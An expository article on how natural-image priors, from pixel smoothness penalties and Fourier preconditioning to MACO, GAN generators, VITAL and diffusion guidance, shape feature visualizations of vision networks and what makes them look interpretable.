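# How natural-image priors affect which network features look interpretable to people

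## How network features are turned into pictures, and what photographs have in common

A feature visualization is a synthetic image that researchers make to see what some part of a vision network responds to. A vision network is a neural network that takes an image as input, most often to sort it into a category such as "gorilla" or "tree frog". Training adjusts millions of numerical weights in the network until the outputs are correct. People learn almost nothing from looking at the weights, so researchers make pictures instead. Almost every current method makes these pictures look more like photographs. Researchers disagree about whether this reveals what the network does or adds something that was never in it.

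### Units, features and activations

A network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. In a convolutional network, a layer consists of channels, and each channel applies one small filter at every position in the image. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) uses a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The network's fifth layer has 256 channels, each of which produces a 13-by-13 grid of numbers. A neuron is one cell of such a grid. A unit is either a neuron or a whole channel, and its activation is the number that measures how strongly it responds to a given image.

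A feature is a pattern that some part of the network responds to. Sometimes a single unit represents a feature fairly cleanly. Yosinski and colleagues tested their network with photographs and objects moved in front of a webcam, and found that channel 151 of the fifth layer responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no category for faces. Other units respond to a mix of things. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a unit in GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. The paper takes such cases as a sign that single units may be the wrong thing to study. A feature can instead be a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a combination of units in fixed proportions.

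To find useful directions, many researchers now train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that splits a layer's activations into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that each SAE feature stands for one concept, whereas a single neuron mixes several. SAE features can be turned into pictures in much the same way as neurons, because both have activations. *SALVE* (2025) applies the procedure used in earlier work on neurons to SAE features, adding the autoencoder's encoder as one extra step in the calculation.

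### Dataset examples and activation maximization

The simplest way to show a feature is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep the ones that activate it most. These dataset examples are real photographs, so they are easy to look at, but they can mislead. The nine photographs that most activated channel 151 all showed human faces, so nobody would have guessed from them that a cat could activate it too. Another channel's top nine suggested that it detected dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. Olah and colleagues also stress that a photograph contains many things at once, some of which merely accompany the cause of the activation. If every top photograph shows a skier on a slope, the feature might be skis, snow or blue sky.

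Activation maximization builds an image from scratch. The procedure starts from random noise. The researcher runs that noise through the network, reads off the activation $a(x)$ of the chosen feature, and computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, which gives, for every pixel and colour, how much the activation would change if that value rose slightly. Then every pixel moves a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

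$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step changes the image but not the network's weights, and then the cycle repeats. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for most of their pictures. Yosinski and colleagues call this approach "network-centric" because it needs the network but no data, and they call the search through photographs "dataset-centric".

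On its own, this recipe does not produce images that people can use. The optimization succeeds in driving the activation very high, but the result is what Olah and colleagues call "an image full of noise and nonsensical high-frequency patterns". Yosinski and colleagues describe such images as collections of "hacks": extreme pixel values, fine regular patterns, and copies of common motifs with no overall structure. With long optimization, some of what the neuron detects in ordinary images tends to appear too, but the fine patterns dominate. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to change a network's output greatly. Researchers still dispute why the patterns arise and whether they are a nuisance or a real part of what the network responds to.

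### What photographs have in common

Photographs are a tiny and very orderly fraction of all the images that a grid of pixels could hold. Their neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and the similarity fades with distance. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) reports a demonstration by Kersten, who asked people to fill in missing pixels in a picture with 16 levels of brightness. If the pixels were unpredictable, each would carry four bits of information. From the share of correct guesses, Kersten estimated that each carried about 1.4 bits.

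The red, green and blue values of a pixel in a photograph also largely rise and fall together, because much of the variation in a scene is in brightness. In photographs of foliage, Ruderman and colleagues found that the responses of the eye's three types of cone separate into uncorrelated parts that correspond roughly to overall brightness, blue against yellow, and red against green. An image whose three colour values vary independently therefore looks garish and wrong, whatever it depicts.

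The remaining regularities are easier to describe in terms of waves. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) discusses photographs that Ruderman and Bialek took in the 1990s in Hacklebarney State Park, New Jersey. One of them is 256 pixels wide and shows a stream, trees and rocks. Like any image, it is exactly the sum of striped patterns of various widths and angles, each a smooth wave from light to dark and back. The spatial frequency of a wave is the number of times it repeats across the picture. A wave that repeats twice helps form large areas, such as the pale water and the dark bank, while one that repeats a hundred times has stripes little more than a pixel wide and helps form details such as leaves and bark.

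Every wave also has an amplitude and a phase. Amplitude, which some papers call magnitude, is the strength of the contrast between the wave's light and dark stripes. Phase is the position of the stripes, so shifting them sideways changes the phase but not the amplitude. The amplitude spectrum lists the strengths of all the waves, and the phase spectrum lists their positions. The photograph can be rebuilt exactly from the two spectra together.

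In photographs, amplitude falls roughly as $1/f$, where $f$ is spatial frequency, so a wave that repeats a hundred times across the picture has about a fiftieth of the contrast of one that repeats twice. Many papers state this law in terms of power, which is amplitude squared and so falls roughly as $1/f^2$. The exponent varies between photographs. For the Hacklebarney pictures, power fell as $1/f^{1.81}$, so the exponent for amplitude was about 0.9. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives a range of 0.8 to 1.5 for amplitude, with a peak at 1.2. But the general shape survives large changes to the images. When Ruderman turned every pixel of the photographs pure black or pure white, the exponent for power changed by only 0.01.

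A power law of this kind means that the statistics stay the same when one zooms in or out. Batterman and Woodward connect this to the way the world breaks up into objects. Brightness changes little within a tree trunk or a rock and jumps at its border, and photographs show the same mixture of smooth patches and sudden jumps at every scale. Ruderman reproduced the law with a toy world of cardboard cut-outs, each a single grey, dropped at random so that some covered others. Simoncelli and Olshausen note a rival explanation, that edges alone have a $1/f^2$ power spectrum, and treat the cause as unsettled.

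Amplitude leaves out most of what a person would recognize. Brightness jumps at the border of a tree trunk, and waves of many frequencies add up to a jump only if their phases line up, so that they all go from dark to light at the same place. Scrambling the phases of the Hacklebarney photograph while keeping every amplitude turns the trunk into something like mottled cloud. Simoncelli and Olshausen show that random noise with a photograph's $1/f$ spectrum has no edges or contours, while a photograph with its amplitudes levelled out and its phases intact keeps its lines and contours. In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, even image patches with natural phases and random amplitudes largely kept their edges. Highly repetitive patterns are an exception to the rule that phase carries an image's structure. *Different symmetries, different mechanisms* shows that the structure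 of a perfectly regular pattern is in its amplitude spectrum.

We can measure the noise from activation maximization with the amplitude spectrum. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used a vision transformer, the newer of the two common network designs, to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, then averaged the pictures' spectra. The pictures had far more energy at high frequencies than the average ImageNet photograph, even though the method already favoured low frequencies. Fel and colleagues did not see this excess in older networks such as LeNet and VGG, so its size depends on the network as well as the procedure.

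### Natural-image priors and the word "interpretable"

A natural-image prior is any penalty, constraint, parameterization or generator that pushes a synthetic image towards the statistics of photographs. In its plainest form the researcher no longer maximizes the activation alone but

$$a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is large for images unlike photographs and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. The word "prior" comes from probability theory, and Zhou and colleagues spell out why it fits. The image that maximizes this expression is also the peak of a probability distribution proportional to $e^{a(x)} \cdot e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. The factor $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$ does not depend on the feature at all. It acts as a belief about which images are likely, fixed before anyone has looked at the network.

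Priors range from a mild penalty on fine detail to a trained image generator that can produce little except realistic pictures. Olah and colleagues put dataset examples at the strictest end of this scale, because they limit the search to real photographs. Current work routinely uses such priors. *SALVE* penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels and jitters the image at every step. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the method of Fel and colleagues, which holds the amplitude spectrum at the average for photographs and changes only the phases.

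Researchers usually defend these choices by saying that they make features more interpretable, which can mean at least three things. It can mean that the picture is legible, so that a person sees a recognizable thing or pattern in it. It can mean that several people independently describe the picture in the same way. Or it can mean that someone who has seen the picture, or read a description of the feature, can predict how the feature will respond to new images. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tests whether descriptions of visual features allow this kind of prediction, using a model instead of a person. The model is given a one-sentence description and two images, and has to pick the image that activates the feature more.

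A picture can be easy to recognize and still mislead people about what a unit responds to. One picture in *Feature Visualization* looks like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes and the downward curve of the skull. Most people would probably give it much the same name. When Olah and colleagues forced the procedure to produce several different pictures for the same unit, some had no eyes and one curved the other way. The photographs that activated the unit included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The unit responded mostly to fur texture, so anyone who relied on the first picture would have predicted its responses badly.

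Zhou and colleagues tested how clear synthetic images were to viewers and how strongly they activated the features they were meant to show, using 100 SAE features from the vision model DINOv3. Four people and two AI models looked at sets of four images without knowing which method had made them, described what the images had in common, and rated the clarity of the shared concept from 1 to 4. Human ratings averaged 1.92 for images with a fixed amplitude spectrum and 2.92 for images from the researchers' own method. That method uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into realistic pictures step by step, as its prior. The two sets activated the features about equally, at 16.51 and 16.20 on average, so the higher ratings came from the change in method, and with it the prior, rather than from stronger activation.

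The descriptions also agreed more closely, with a spread of 0.25 compared with 0.29, but this result is not quite independent of the clarity ratings because the calculation gives more weight to descriptions with high ratings. Nobody in the study had to predict a feature's response to a new image, so the ratings don't show whether the clearer pictures also reflected more accurately what drives the features.

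A picture of a network feature may be legible because of the feature itself, because of the prior used to make the picture, or because people readily see objects in a few well-placed edges. Defenders of natural-image priors hold that a network's behaviour is meaningful only on images like those it learned from. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) write in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* that it is essentially "unspecified" on other images. On this view, a picture has to stay close to photographs to show anything worth knowing. Critics hold that a prior can make a feature seem to have a meaning it does not have, and can hide patterns that the network uses. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the second risk in their own method, writing that it may miss "non-natural but model-relevant evidence".

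## How each kind of prior changes the picture

In its plainest form, a natural-image prior is a penalty $R(x)$ subtracted from the activation $a(x)$, so the picture is the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

Newer methods bring in the statistics of photographs in other ways, such as fixing the amplitude spectrum or using a trained generator to produce the picture. Each changes the picture differently, and the differences are easiest to see with a unit simple enough that one can work out its picture by hand.

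### One best image or many likely ones

The penalty in this formula acts as a prior proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. This prior can be odd, since if $R$ sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, the most likely image is blank.

Zhou and colleagues object that the most likely image may be nothing like a typical one. Their example is a list of $d$ independent random numbers, each drawn from the standard bell curve. The most likely list is all zeros, but a random list's distance from zero is nearly always close to $\sqrt{d}$, and the chance that it is within half that distance is at most $e^{-9d/64}$. For a list of 1,000 numbers, far fewer than a small image has, that chance is less than one in $10^{60}$. An image at the peak of a distribution can therefore have a very high activation and still look unlike anything the distribution would normally produce.

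They propose to draw many images at random from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of photographs and $\beta$ is the strength of the feature's influence. At $\beta = 0$ the draws are ordinary photographs. At $\beta = 1$, an image with an activation three units higher than another's becomes about 20 times likelier relative to it than it was before. Zhou and colleagues prove that, among all distributions whose average activation reaches a given level, $q$ departs least from $p$. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

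### A unit simple enough to work out by hand

A linear unit multiplies every pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so $a(x) = w \cdot x$. Suppose also that images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, a table of how every pair of pixels varies together. Then

$$q(x) \propto e^{-\frac{1}{2}x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x + \beta w \cdot x} \propto e^{-\frac{1}{2}(x - \beta\Sigma w)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \beta\Sigma w)}$$

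This is again a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, but its mean is $\beta \Sigma w$ instead of zero. Every draw from it is the picture $\beta \Sigma w$ plus ordinary image texture that doesn't depend on the unit. The single best image is $\beta \Sigma w$ without the texture, provided that the penalty is $R(x) = \frac{1}{2}x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$ and $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Zhou and colleagues show that if the unit's responses have mean 0 and variance 1 on photographs, they have mean $\beta$ and the same variance on draws from $q$.

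Without a prior, the gradient with respect to the pixels is $w$, and activation maximization from a blank image produces a multiple of $w$. The prior replaces $w$ with $\Sigma w$, which blends what the unit weights with whatever accompanies it in photographs. For a unit that responds to a single pixel, the prior changes the picture from a dot to a soft blob, because the neighbours of a bright pixel tend to be bright. A unit that responds only to red gets a nearly grey picture, because green and blue mostly rise along with red.

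The effect on fine detail is larger. If the statistics are the same everywhere in the image, $\Sigma$ acts on each wave separately, multiplying it by its power in photographs, which falls as $1/f^2$. If a unit gives equal weight to a coarse wave with 4 cycles across the image and a fine wave with 64, the fine part of the picture has 1/256 of the amplitude of the coarse part, because the coarse wave has $(64/4)^2 = 256$ times the power in photographs. In a photograph, the amplitude ratio would be about 1/16, since amplitude falls as $1/f$. Hardly anyone looking at the picture would notice that the unit responds to fine detail.

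Suppose a second unit has a weight on the fine wave 16 times larger than the first unit's. The fine part then appears at $16/256 = 1/16$ of the coarse part's amplitude, the same ratio as in a photograph. On photographs, each wave contributes its squared weight times its power to the variance of a unit's response. The two waves contribute equally in the second unit, because $16^2/256 = 1$. In the first unit, the fine wave accounts for 1/257 of the variance, or about 0.4%.

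The first unit's picture is a good guide to why the unit responds more to one photograph than to another, since fine detail contributes almost nothing to that difference. But it is misleading about what could change the unit's response. Adding the fine wave to an image raises the activation just as much as adding the coarse wave at the same contrast, and the picture doesn't show this. Much of the dispute over natural-image priors is about which of these two things a picture should show.

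### Penalties on fine detail

The penalty that Mahendran and Vedaldi use compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below. For one colour, and leaving out constants, it is

$$R(x) = \sum_{u,v} \Big[ (x_{u+1,v} - x_{u,v})^2 + (x_{u,v+1} - x_{u,v})^2 \Big]^{b/2}$$

With the exponent $b = 2$, their usual setting, the penalty $R$ is a sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In a wave of frequency $f$ and amplitude $A$, those differences are roughly proportional to $fA$, so the penalty grows as $f^2A^2$. The matching prior, $e^{-\lambda R}$, is then a Gaussian in which power falls as $1/f^2$. This smoothness penalty is therefore nearly the same as the Gaussian prior in the worked example, and it shrinks the fine part of the first unit's picture by about the same factor. The match is only rough for waves a few pixels wide.

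With $b = 1$ the penalty is total variation in the strict sense. A change from dark to light then adds the same penalty whether it happens in one jump or over fifty pixels, so the penalty allows sharp edges and favours flat patches with clean borders. But when Mahendran and Vedaldi used this setting to reconstruct a photograph of a spoonbill from a network's activations, the result contained isolated spikes. A sharp change adds the least penalty when its perimeter is very small, so the optimization concentrates changes at single points. Raising the exponent to 1.5 or 2 removed the spikes but blurred the picture. An exponent below 1 would match the brightness differences in photographs better, but it makes the spikes worse.

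These penalties also need a limit on contrast, because doubling the contrast of an image doubles the activation of a linear unit. Much the same happens in networks that lack normalization layers to rescale activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi cap the intensity of each pixel and add a penalty that rises steeply before the cap, because many pixels ended up stuck at the cap when it was used alone.

Other researchers blur the image slightly after every step. *Feature Visualization* points out that this amounts to a penalty on the squared amplitude of each wave, with a larger penalty at higher frequencies. For the linear unit, each step adds a fixed amount to a wave's amplitude, and the blur then keeps a fraction $k$ of the total. The wave stops growing when the loss balances the gain, at $k/(1-k)$ times the amount added per step. A coarse wave that keeps 99% of its amplitude through each blur therefore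 grows to 99 times the amount added per step, while a fine wave that keeps half grows only to the amount added in a single step.

All of these penalties favour large shapes and smooth shading. They also suppress legitimate fine detail, such as fur, fabric and fine print. Blurring and $b = 2$ weaken edges as well, which both *Feature Visualization* and Fel and colleagues count as a drawback. A bilateral filter damages edges less because it smooths within regions but not across strong borders.

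### Random shifts, turns and changes of size

Many methods move the image at random before each optimization step. For most of their pictures, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, enlarged or shrank it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. These movements are not based on photographs. They change the first term of the objective, not the penalty, so the optimization maximizes the feature's average activation over many slightly different copies of the image.

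For a linear unit, averaging over shifted images is equivalent to averaging over shifted weights. Suppose the image is 256 pixels wide and the shift is a random whole number from 0 to 15 pixels. The wave with 64 cycles repeats every 4 pixels, so the shifts cover four full cycles and its average is zero. The wave with 4 cycles repeats every 64 pixels and keeps about 90% of its strength. Rotation and scaling weaken fine patterns that stretch across the whole image just as much. Resizing the image by 5% moves a point at the edge by more than 6 pixels, which is one and a half cycles of the fine wave but only a tenth of a cycle of the coarse one.

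Mahendran and Vedaldi found that random shifts made the picture for a unit that responds to tree frogs crisper and brought out larger structures, even though the reasoning above predicts blur. This happens because the early layers of a convolutional network skip positions as they scan the image, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient that stays fixed to the pixel grid. A random shift at each step puts the checkerboard on a different part of the picture, so it cancels out over many steps. The frog remains because a unit deep in the network responds about equally to a frog a few pixels to the left.

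Random movements favour patterns that keep their effect when they move a little, and work against any feature that depends on exact position, angle or size. This includes many adversarial patterns, but it would also include a genuine feature that depends on, say, the exact spacing of a grid of dots. Deeper networks seem to need more and larger movements, and Fel and colleagues report that for modern architectures no number of movements is enough.

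### Fourier preconditioning

*Feature Visualization* also describes a method in which the researcher adjusts a set of numbers $z_f$, one for each wave, instead of pixels, and adds no penalty. To form the image, the computer multiplies each $z_f$ by a scale $s_f$ that falls as $1/f$, like the amplitudes in photographs, and adds up the waves. Similarly, Olah and colleagues measured how the three colour values vary together in the training photographs and used this to build three new colour coordinates that vary independently.

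The change alters every step. The scale $s_f$ multiplies the gradient on its way back to $z_f$, then multiplies the resulting change in $z_f$ on its way into the image. The image therefore changes by the ordinary gradient times $s_f^2$, which falls as $1/f^2$. If the process starts from a blank image and takes plain gradient steps, the picture of a linear unit is always a multiple of $\Sigma w$, the same picture that the Gaussian prior gave, even though no one has specified a prior.

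The new coordinates still can't change which images have the highest activation. With a mild penalty on overall contrast, for example, the linear unit has a single best picture, a multiple of $w$. Plain and preconditioned ascent both reach it, but preconditioned ascent brings the coarse wave to its final strength 256 times as fast as the fine one. Stopping early therefore gives a picture of the coarse wave almost alone, even though both waves would reach full strength if the ascent ran long enough.

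A deep unit has many local peaks, which are images that no small change can improve. Preconditioning changes which peak the ascent reaches from a given starting point. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. Their pictures kept improving as they multiplied the number of steps, which suggests that preconditioning only reaches the same result faster. But when they turned off every other prior, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns. The linear unit suggests that the two effects are hard to separate in any run that stops before converging, and Olah and colleagues report that their runs had not converged.

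The picture also depends on the optimizer. Olah and colleagues used Adam, a common variant of gradient ascent that adjusts the step for each number separately, so that numbers with small gradients move about as fast as those with large ones. A linear unit's gradient never changes, so under Adam the size of its weights has almost no effect on the picture. All the $z_f$ grow at about the same rate, and the scale $s_f$ alone sets their amplitudes in the picture. Both example units would then show the fine wave at about 1/16 the amplitude of the coarse one, although one unit weights the fine wave 16 times as heavily as the other unit does.

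The pictures tend towards broad shapes and believable colours. Fine patterns emerge more slowly, but they still appear wherever the gradient keeps reinforcing them. Fel and colleagues think this is what goes wrong in very deep networks, where high frequencies eventually overwhelm the picture.

### Fixed amplitudes

Their own method, Magnitude Constrained Optimization (MACO), closes off that route. Fel and colleagues first compute the average amplitude $r_f$ of each wave over the photographs in ImageNet. Then they form the image from these amplitudes and a set of adjustable phases $\varphi_f$:

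$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\, e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, the operation that adds up the waves. At each step they add a little random noise, cut out a random piece of the image (about 25% on average), enlarge it and pass it to the network. The gradient then changes the phases and nothing else. They take 256 such steps. There is no $\lambda$ to choose, and half as many numbers to adjust, since the amplitudes never move. The choice of phase over amplitude rests on experiments in human vision.

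For a linear unit, and leaving out the random pieces and the noise, one can write down the result. Let the weights, taken apart into waves, have amplitudes $|W_f|$ and phases $\theta_f$. Up to a constant, the activation is

$$a(x) = \sum_f |W_f|\, r_f \cos(\varphi_f - \theta_f)$$

Each wave has its own term, which is largest when $\varphi_f = \theta_f$, whatever the size of the weight. So the best picture combines the amplitudes of the average photograph with the phases of the weights, and the relative sizes of the weights don't affect it. The two example units get the same picture, as would a third unit with a thousandth of the weight on the fine wave.

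The table gives the amplitude of the fine part relative to the coarse part for the two example units, assuming that average amplitudes fall exactly as $1/f$. In photographs, the ratio is 1/16.

| Method | Equal weights | Fine weight 16 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 1 | 16 |
| Gaussian prior, or (roughly) squared pixel differences | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| Fourier preconditioning, plain gradient steps | 1/256 | 1/16 |
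| Fourier preconditioning with Adam | about 1/16 | about 1/16 |
| MACO | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The example units respond to only two waves, but a MACO picture contains all of them. A wave with zero weight has zero gradient, so its phase stays where it started. If the starting phases are random, the two waves that matter are mixed with a mottled pattern of waves that the unit ignores, each at the full strength it has in an average photograph. Fel and colleagues reduce this problem with a transparency map. They average the size of the gradient at every pixel over the whole run and fade out the areas where the average is small. The map can hide irrelevant areas of the picture, but irrelevant waves remain visible in the relevant areas.

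Units deep in a real network are not linear, which limits what the example can show. Close to any given image, a deep unit behaves roughly like a linear one with the gradient in place of $w$, so the calculations describe single small steps fairly well. But the gradient changes as the image changes. For example, a unit that detects an eye may respond to fine detail only once the image contains a dark disc, and then the best phase for one wave depends on the phases of the others. MACO can also concentrate the fine waves in one region by aligning their phases there, without changing the overall spectrum. So two deep units that differ in their use of fine detail may well get different MACO pictures. The example still shows that the amount of fine detail in a picture does not directly measure how strongly a unit responds to fine detail, because that amount also depends heavily on the method. Experiments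 are needed to find out how often this misleads people about real networks.

MACO suits features made of edges, contours and shapes, because these depend on how phases align. It is a poor fit for features that depend on how much energy the image has at certain frequencies, such as a perfectly regular grating that fills the image, an unusually sharp texture or a large blank area. The fixed spectrum also generally keeps the picture below the highest activation possible at its contrast. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture, particularly of a spurious feature, may need a spectrum that differs from that of natural images.

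### Pictures from a generator

An average spectrum captures little of what photographs show, and leaves out eyes, fur and horizons. A generator, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers (a code) into a realistic image, supplies all of these.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator that had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The generator was trained to produce images that matched the original photographs pixel by pixel, produced similar activations in a comparison network, and fooled another network trained to tell real photographs from generated ones. Training a generator against such a network is the defining idea of a generative adversarial network (GAN).

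To make a picture, the researchers start with a code $y$, let the generator $G$ turn it into an image, and feed the image to the network under study. The gradient of the unit's activation flows back through that network, through the image and through the generator to the code. Both networks stay fixed, and only the code changes, so as to maximize

$$a(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert$$

with $\lambda = 0.005$. Nguyen and colleagues also keep each number in the code between zero and three standard deviations, as measured on real photographs, and this improved the images a good deal. They chose $\lambda$, the step size and the number of steps by trying random settings and keeping those with the best-looking results. That selection is itself a kind of prior, because it favours whatever people find convincing.

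If a generator were linear, with $x = Gy$, each plain gradient step on $y$ would change the picture by a multiple of $GG^\top w$, so $GG^\top$ would take the place of $\Sigma$. The Gaussian prior with a $1/f^2$ spectrum made unlikely patterns faint but still possible, whereas a generator excludes patterns it can't produce, no matter how heavily the unit weights them.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their generator's pictures of hidden units with those from an older method based on total variation. The two methods often agreed about what a unit detects. The generator gave more realistic colour and texture but drew the faces of people and animals badly, so someone who saw only its pictures could easily take a face unit for something else.

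The generator's design also affects the picture's layout. The pictures were full of repeated fragments when the code came from CaffeNet's third or fifth layer, but showed coherent objects when it came from the sixth, whose units each receive information from the whole image. Nguyen and colleagues used the sixth layer and concluded that even the classifier's output units capture an object's overall structure. This conclusion is uncertain because whether the structure appeared depended on which layer the code came from.

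Researchers tested how much the pictures owed to the generator by training three networks with the same design as CaffeNet, each on 1,000 ordinary categories and 1,000 altered ones. The altered photographs had their quarters shuffled in one network, their colour channels swapped in another, and were blurred in the third. The generator had been trained only on normal photographs, but its pictures of the units for altered categories still showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail. So the generator doesn't make every unit appear to prefer normal objects. However, all three alterations are large changes that the generator turned out to be able to draw. The test doesn't cover patterns it can't produce, such as the faint high-frequency patterns of adversarial examples.

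Pictures from a generator are also hard to compare across networks. They were best for CaffeNet, worse for GoogLeNet and worst for ResNet, a much deeper network. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the generator works better on networks similar to the one it was trained with, though greater depth may also weaken the gradient. Either way, the worse pictures of ResNet's units are not evidence that those units have less clear features.

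### Matching real photographs inside the network

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) look for an image that produces the same distribution of activations inside the network as a reference set of real photographs, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. For an output unit, such as the one for "zebra", the reference set is a random selection of photographs from that category. For a unit in the middle of the network, it consists of the image patches that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph.

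The method compares the current picture with a reference photograph one channel at a time, at a few layers. Suppose a channel has the activations 5, 1, 0 and 0 at four positions in the photograph, and 5, 4, 3 and 2 in the picture. The method sorts both lists and compares them rank by rank, so the highest value in the picture stays at 5 while the others are pulled towards 1, 0 and 0. If the channel detects eyes, this turns a picture with eyes everywhere into a picture with one eye. With several reference photographs, the method averages their sorted lists first. A gradient step then changes the pixels to reduce the squared differences plus small penalties on total variation and overall contrast.

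Sorting discards position, so this comparison doesn't constrain where the eye should be. Görgün and colleagues note that their method, like competing methods, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

Matching alone would also copy whatever tends to surround the thing a unit detects. For example, many reference patches for a unit that detects birds' beaks contain grass, so a faithful match would include the grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score before they compare. They compute the score with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the unit and divides its activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it. In one of their examples, a unit that detects ears receives input from a layer in which one channel is active on the ears and another on the background. Only the ears get a high relevance score, so the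 background largely disappears from the picture.

VITAL discourages repeated motifs and strange colours unless the reference photographs contain them, so it will hardly ever reveal a pattern that excites a unit but is missing from those photographs. In this respect, its output resembles a set of dataset examples condensed into one image, with some of the incidental content removed. If the photographs omit an aspect of the feature, as they omitted cats for Yosinski and colleagues' face channel, the picture will very likely omit it too.

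### Steering a diffusion model

Zhou and colleagues' own method, EnergyDPS, aims at draws from $q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$, with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet in the role of $p$. EnergyDPS adds a nudge at every step from noise to picture:

1. From the current noisy image, the diffusion model estimates what the finished, clean image will look like.
2. The vision network and the sparse autoencoder process this estimate, and the researcher reads off the activation of the chosen SAE feature.
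3. The computer works out how a change in the noisy image would raise that activation.
4. The diffusion model takes its usual step towards a cleaner image, and the method adds a small push in the direction from step 3, in proportion to $\beta$.

An SAE feature has an activation at each position of a 16-by-16 grid, so Zhou and colleagues first combine these into one number, weighting the highest value at 30% and the average of the positive parts at 70%. This helped suppress repeated textures. They also stop pushing the activation higher whenever it exceeds a preset cap.

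The procedure only approximates draws from $q$. Exact sampling would require computing how the feature changes the distribution of noisy images at every noise level, which nobody can do for a real network. Zhou and colleagues instead use the activation of the estimated clean image. This substitute is exact for a linear unit and Gaussian images, given the right step sizes, but is not guaranteed to be exact for deep features. One could train another network to learn the effect of a feature at each noise level, but would have to repeat the training for each of thousands of features.

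A single EnergyDPS picture is hard to read because every draw mixes the feature with unrelated image content. In the linear case, each draw is $\beta\Sigma w$ plus random texture, and only $\beta\Sigma w$ stays the same across draws. The raters in Zhou and colleagues' study therefore saw four images at a time and described what they had in common. With a realistic $p$, the unrelated content consists of whole scenes, so a viewer may mistake an unrelated object for the feature if it happens to appear in all four images.

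The guidance strength $\beta$ changes what the images show as well as how clear they are. For one feature, weakly guided images showed green surfaces and painted lines like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. With stronger guidance, a tennis ball appeared consistently and the surroundings became more varied. A method that showed only the most strongly guided images would have presented this as a ball feature and left out the court.

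Zhou and colleagues also used a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images to check how far a feature can pull images away from the diffusion model's ordinary output. Two unguided sets differed by 0.32. Sets guided by a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes differed from unguided images by 29.7 at an average activation of 6.17, and by 64.66 at 16.17. These distances show that the guidance does more than pick out slightly unusual photographs.

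EnergyDPS can't add material to which the diffusion model assigns almost no probability. It favours features that show up as objects, parts and textures in plausible scenes, and it works against features whose strongest triggers don't look like photographs. The diffusion model's training data determine what counts as plausible. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, one automatic score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and another barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that such pictures should be interpreted relative to the prior used to generate them.

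## The case for natural-image priors

A natural-image prior greatly changes the picture of a feature, so people who use one need a reason for choosing photographs as the standard. Their main reason is that the network learned from photographs and is used on new ones, so they want to know what a feature does when the network processes photographs.

### Responses that training never tested

The argument is simplest for a linear unit that reads the pixels directly. Each training step changes the unit's weights by a multiple of the training image. If a wave of some spatial frequency were absent from the training photographs, no step would change the unit's weight on it. Without weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, that weight would keep its random initial value. Activation maximization without a prior would still include the wave in its image, in proportion to this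 random weight. The Gaussian prior multiplies each wave's weight by that wave's power in photographs, so it would remove the wave.

The argument is weaker because real photographs have at least a little energy at every frequency, so training does adjust the weights on high frequencies, though usually more slowly than those on low frequencies. The prior shrinks a large high-frequency weight whether it is left over from random initialization or the network learned it because it helps.

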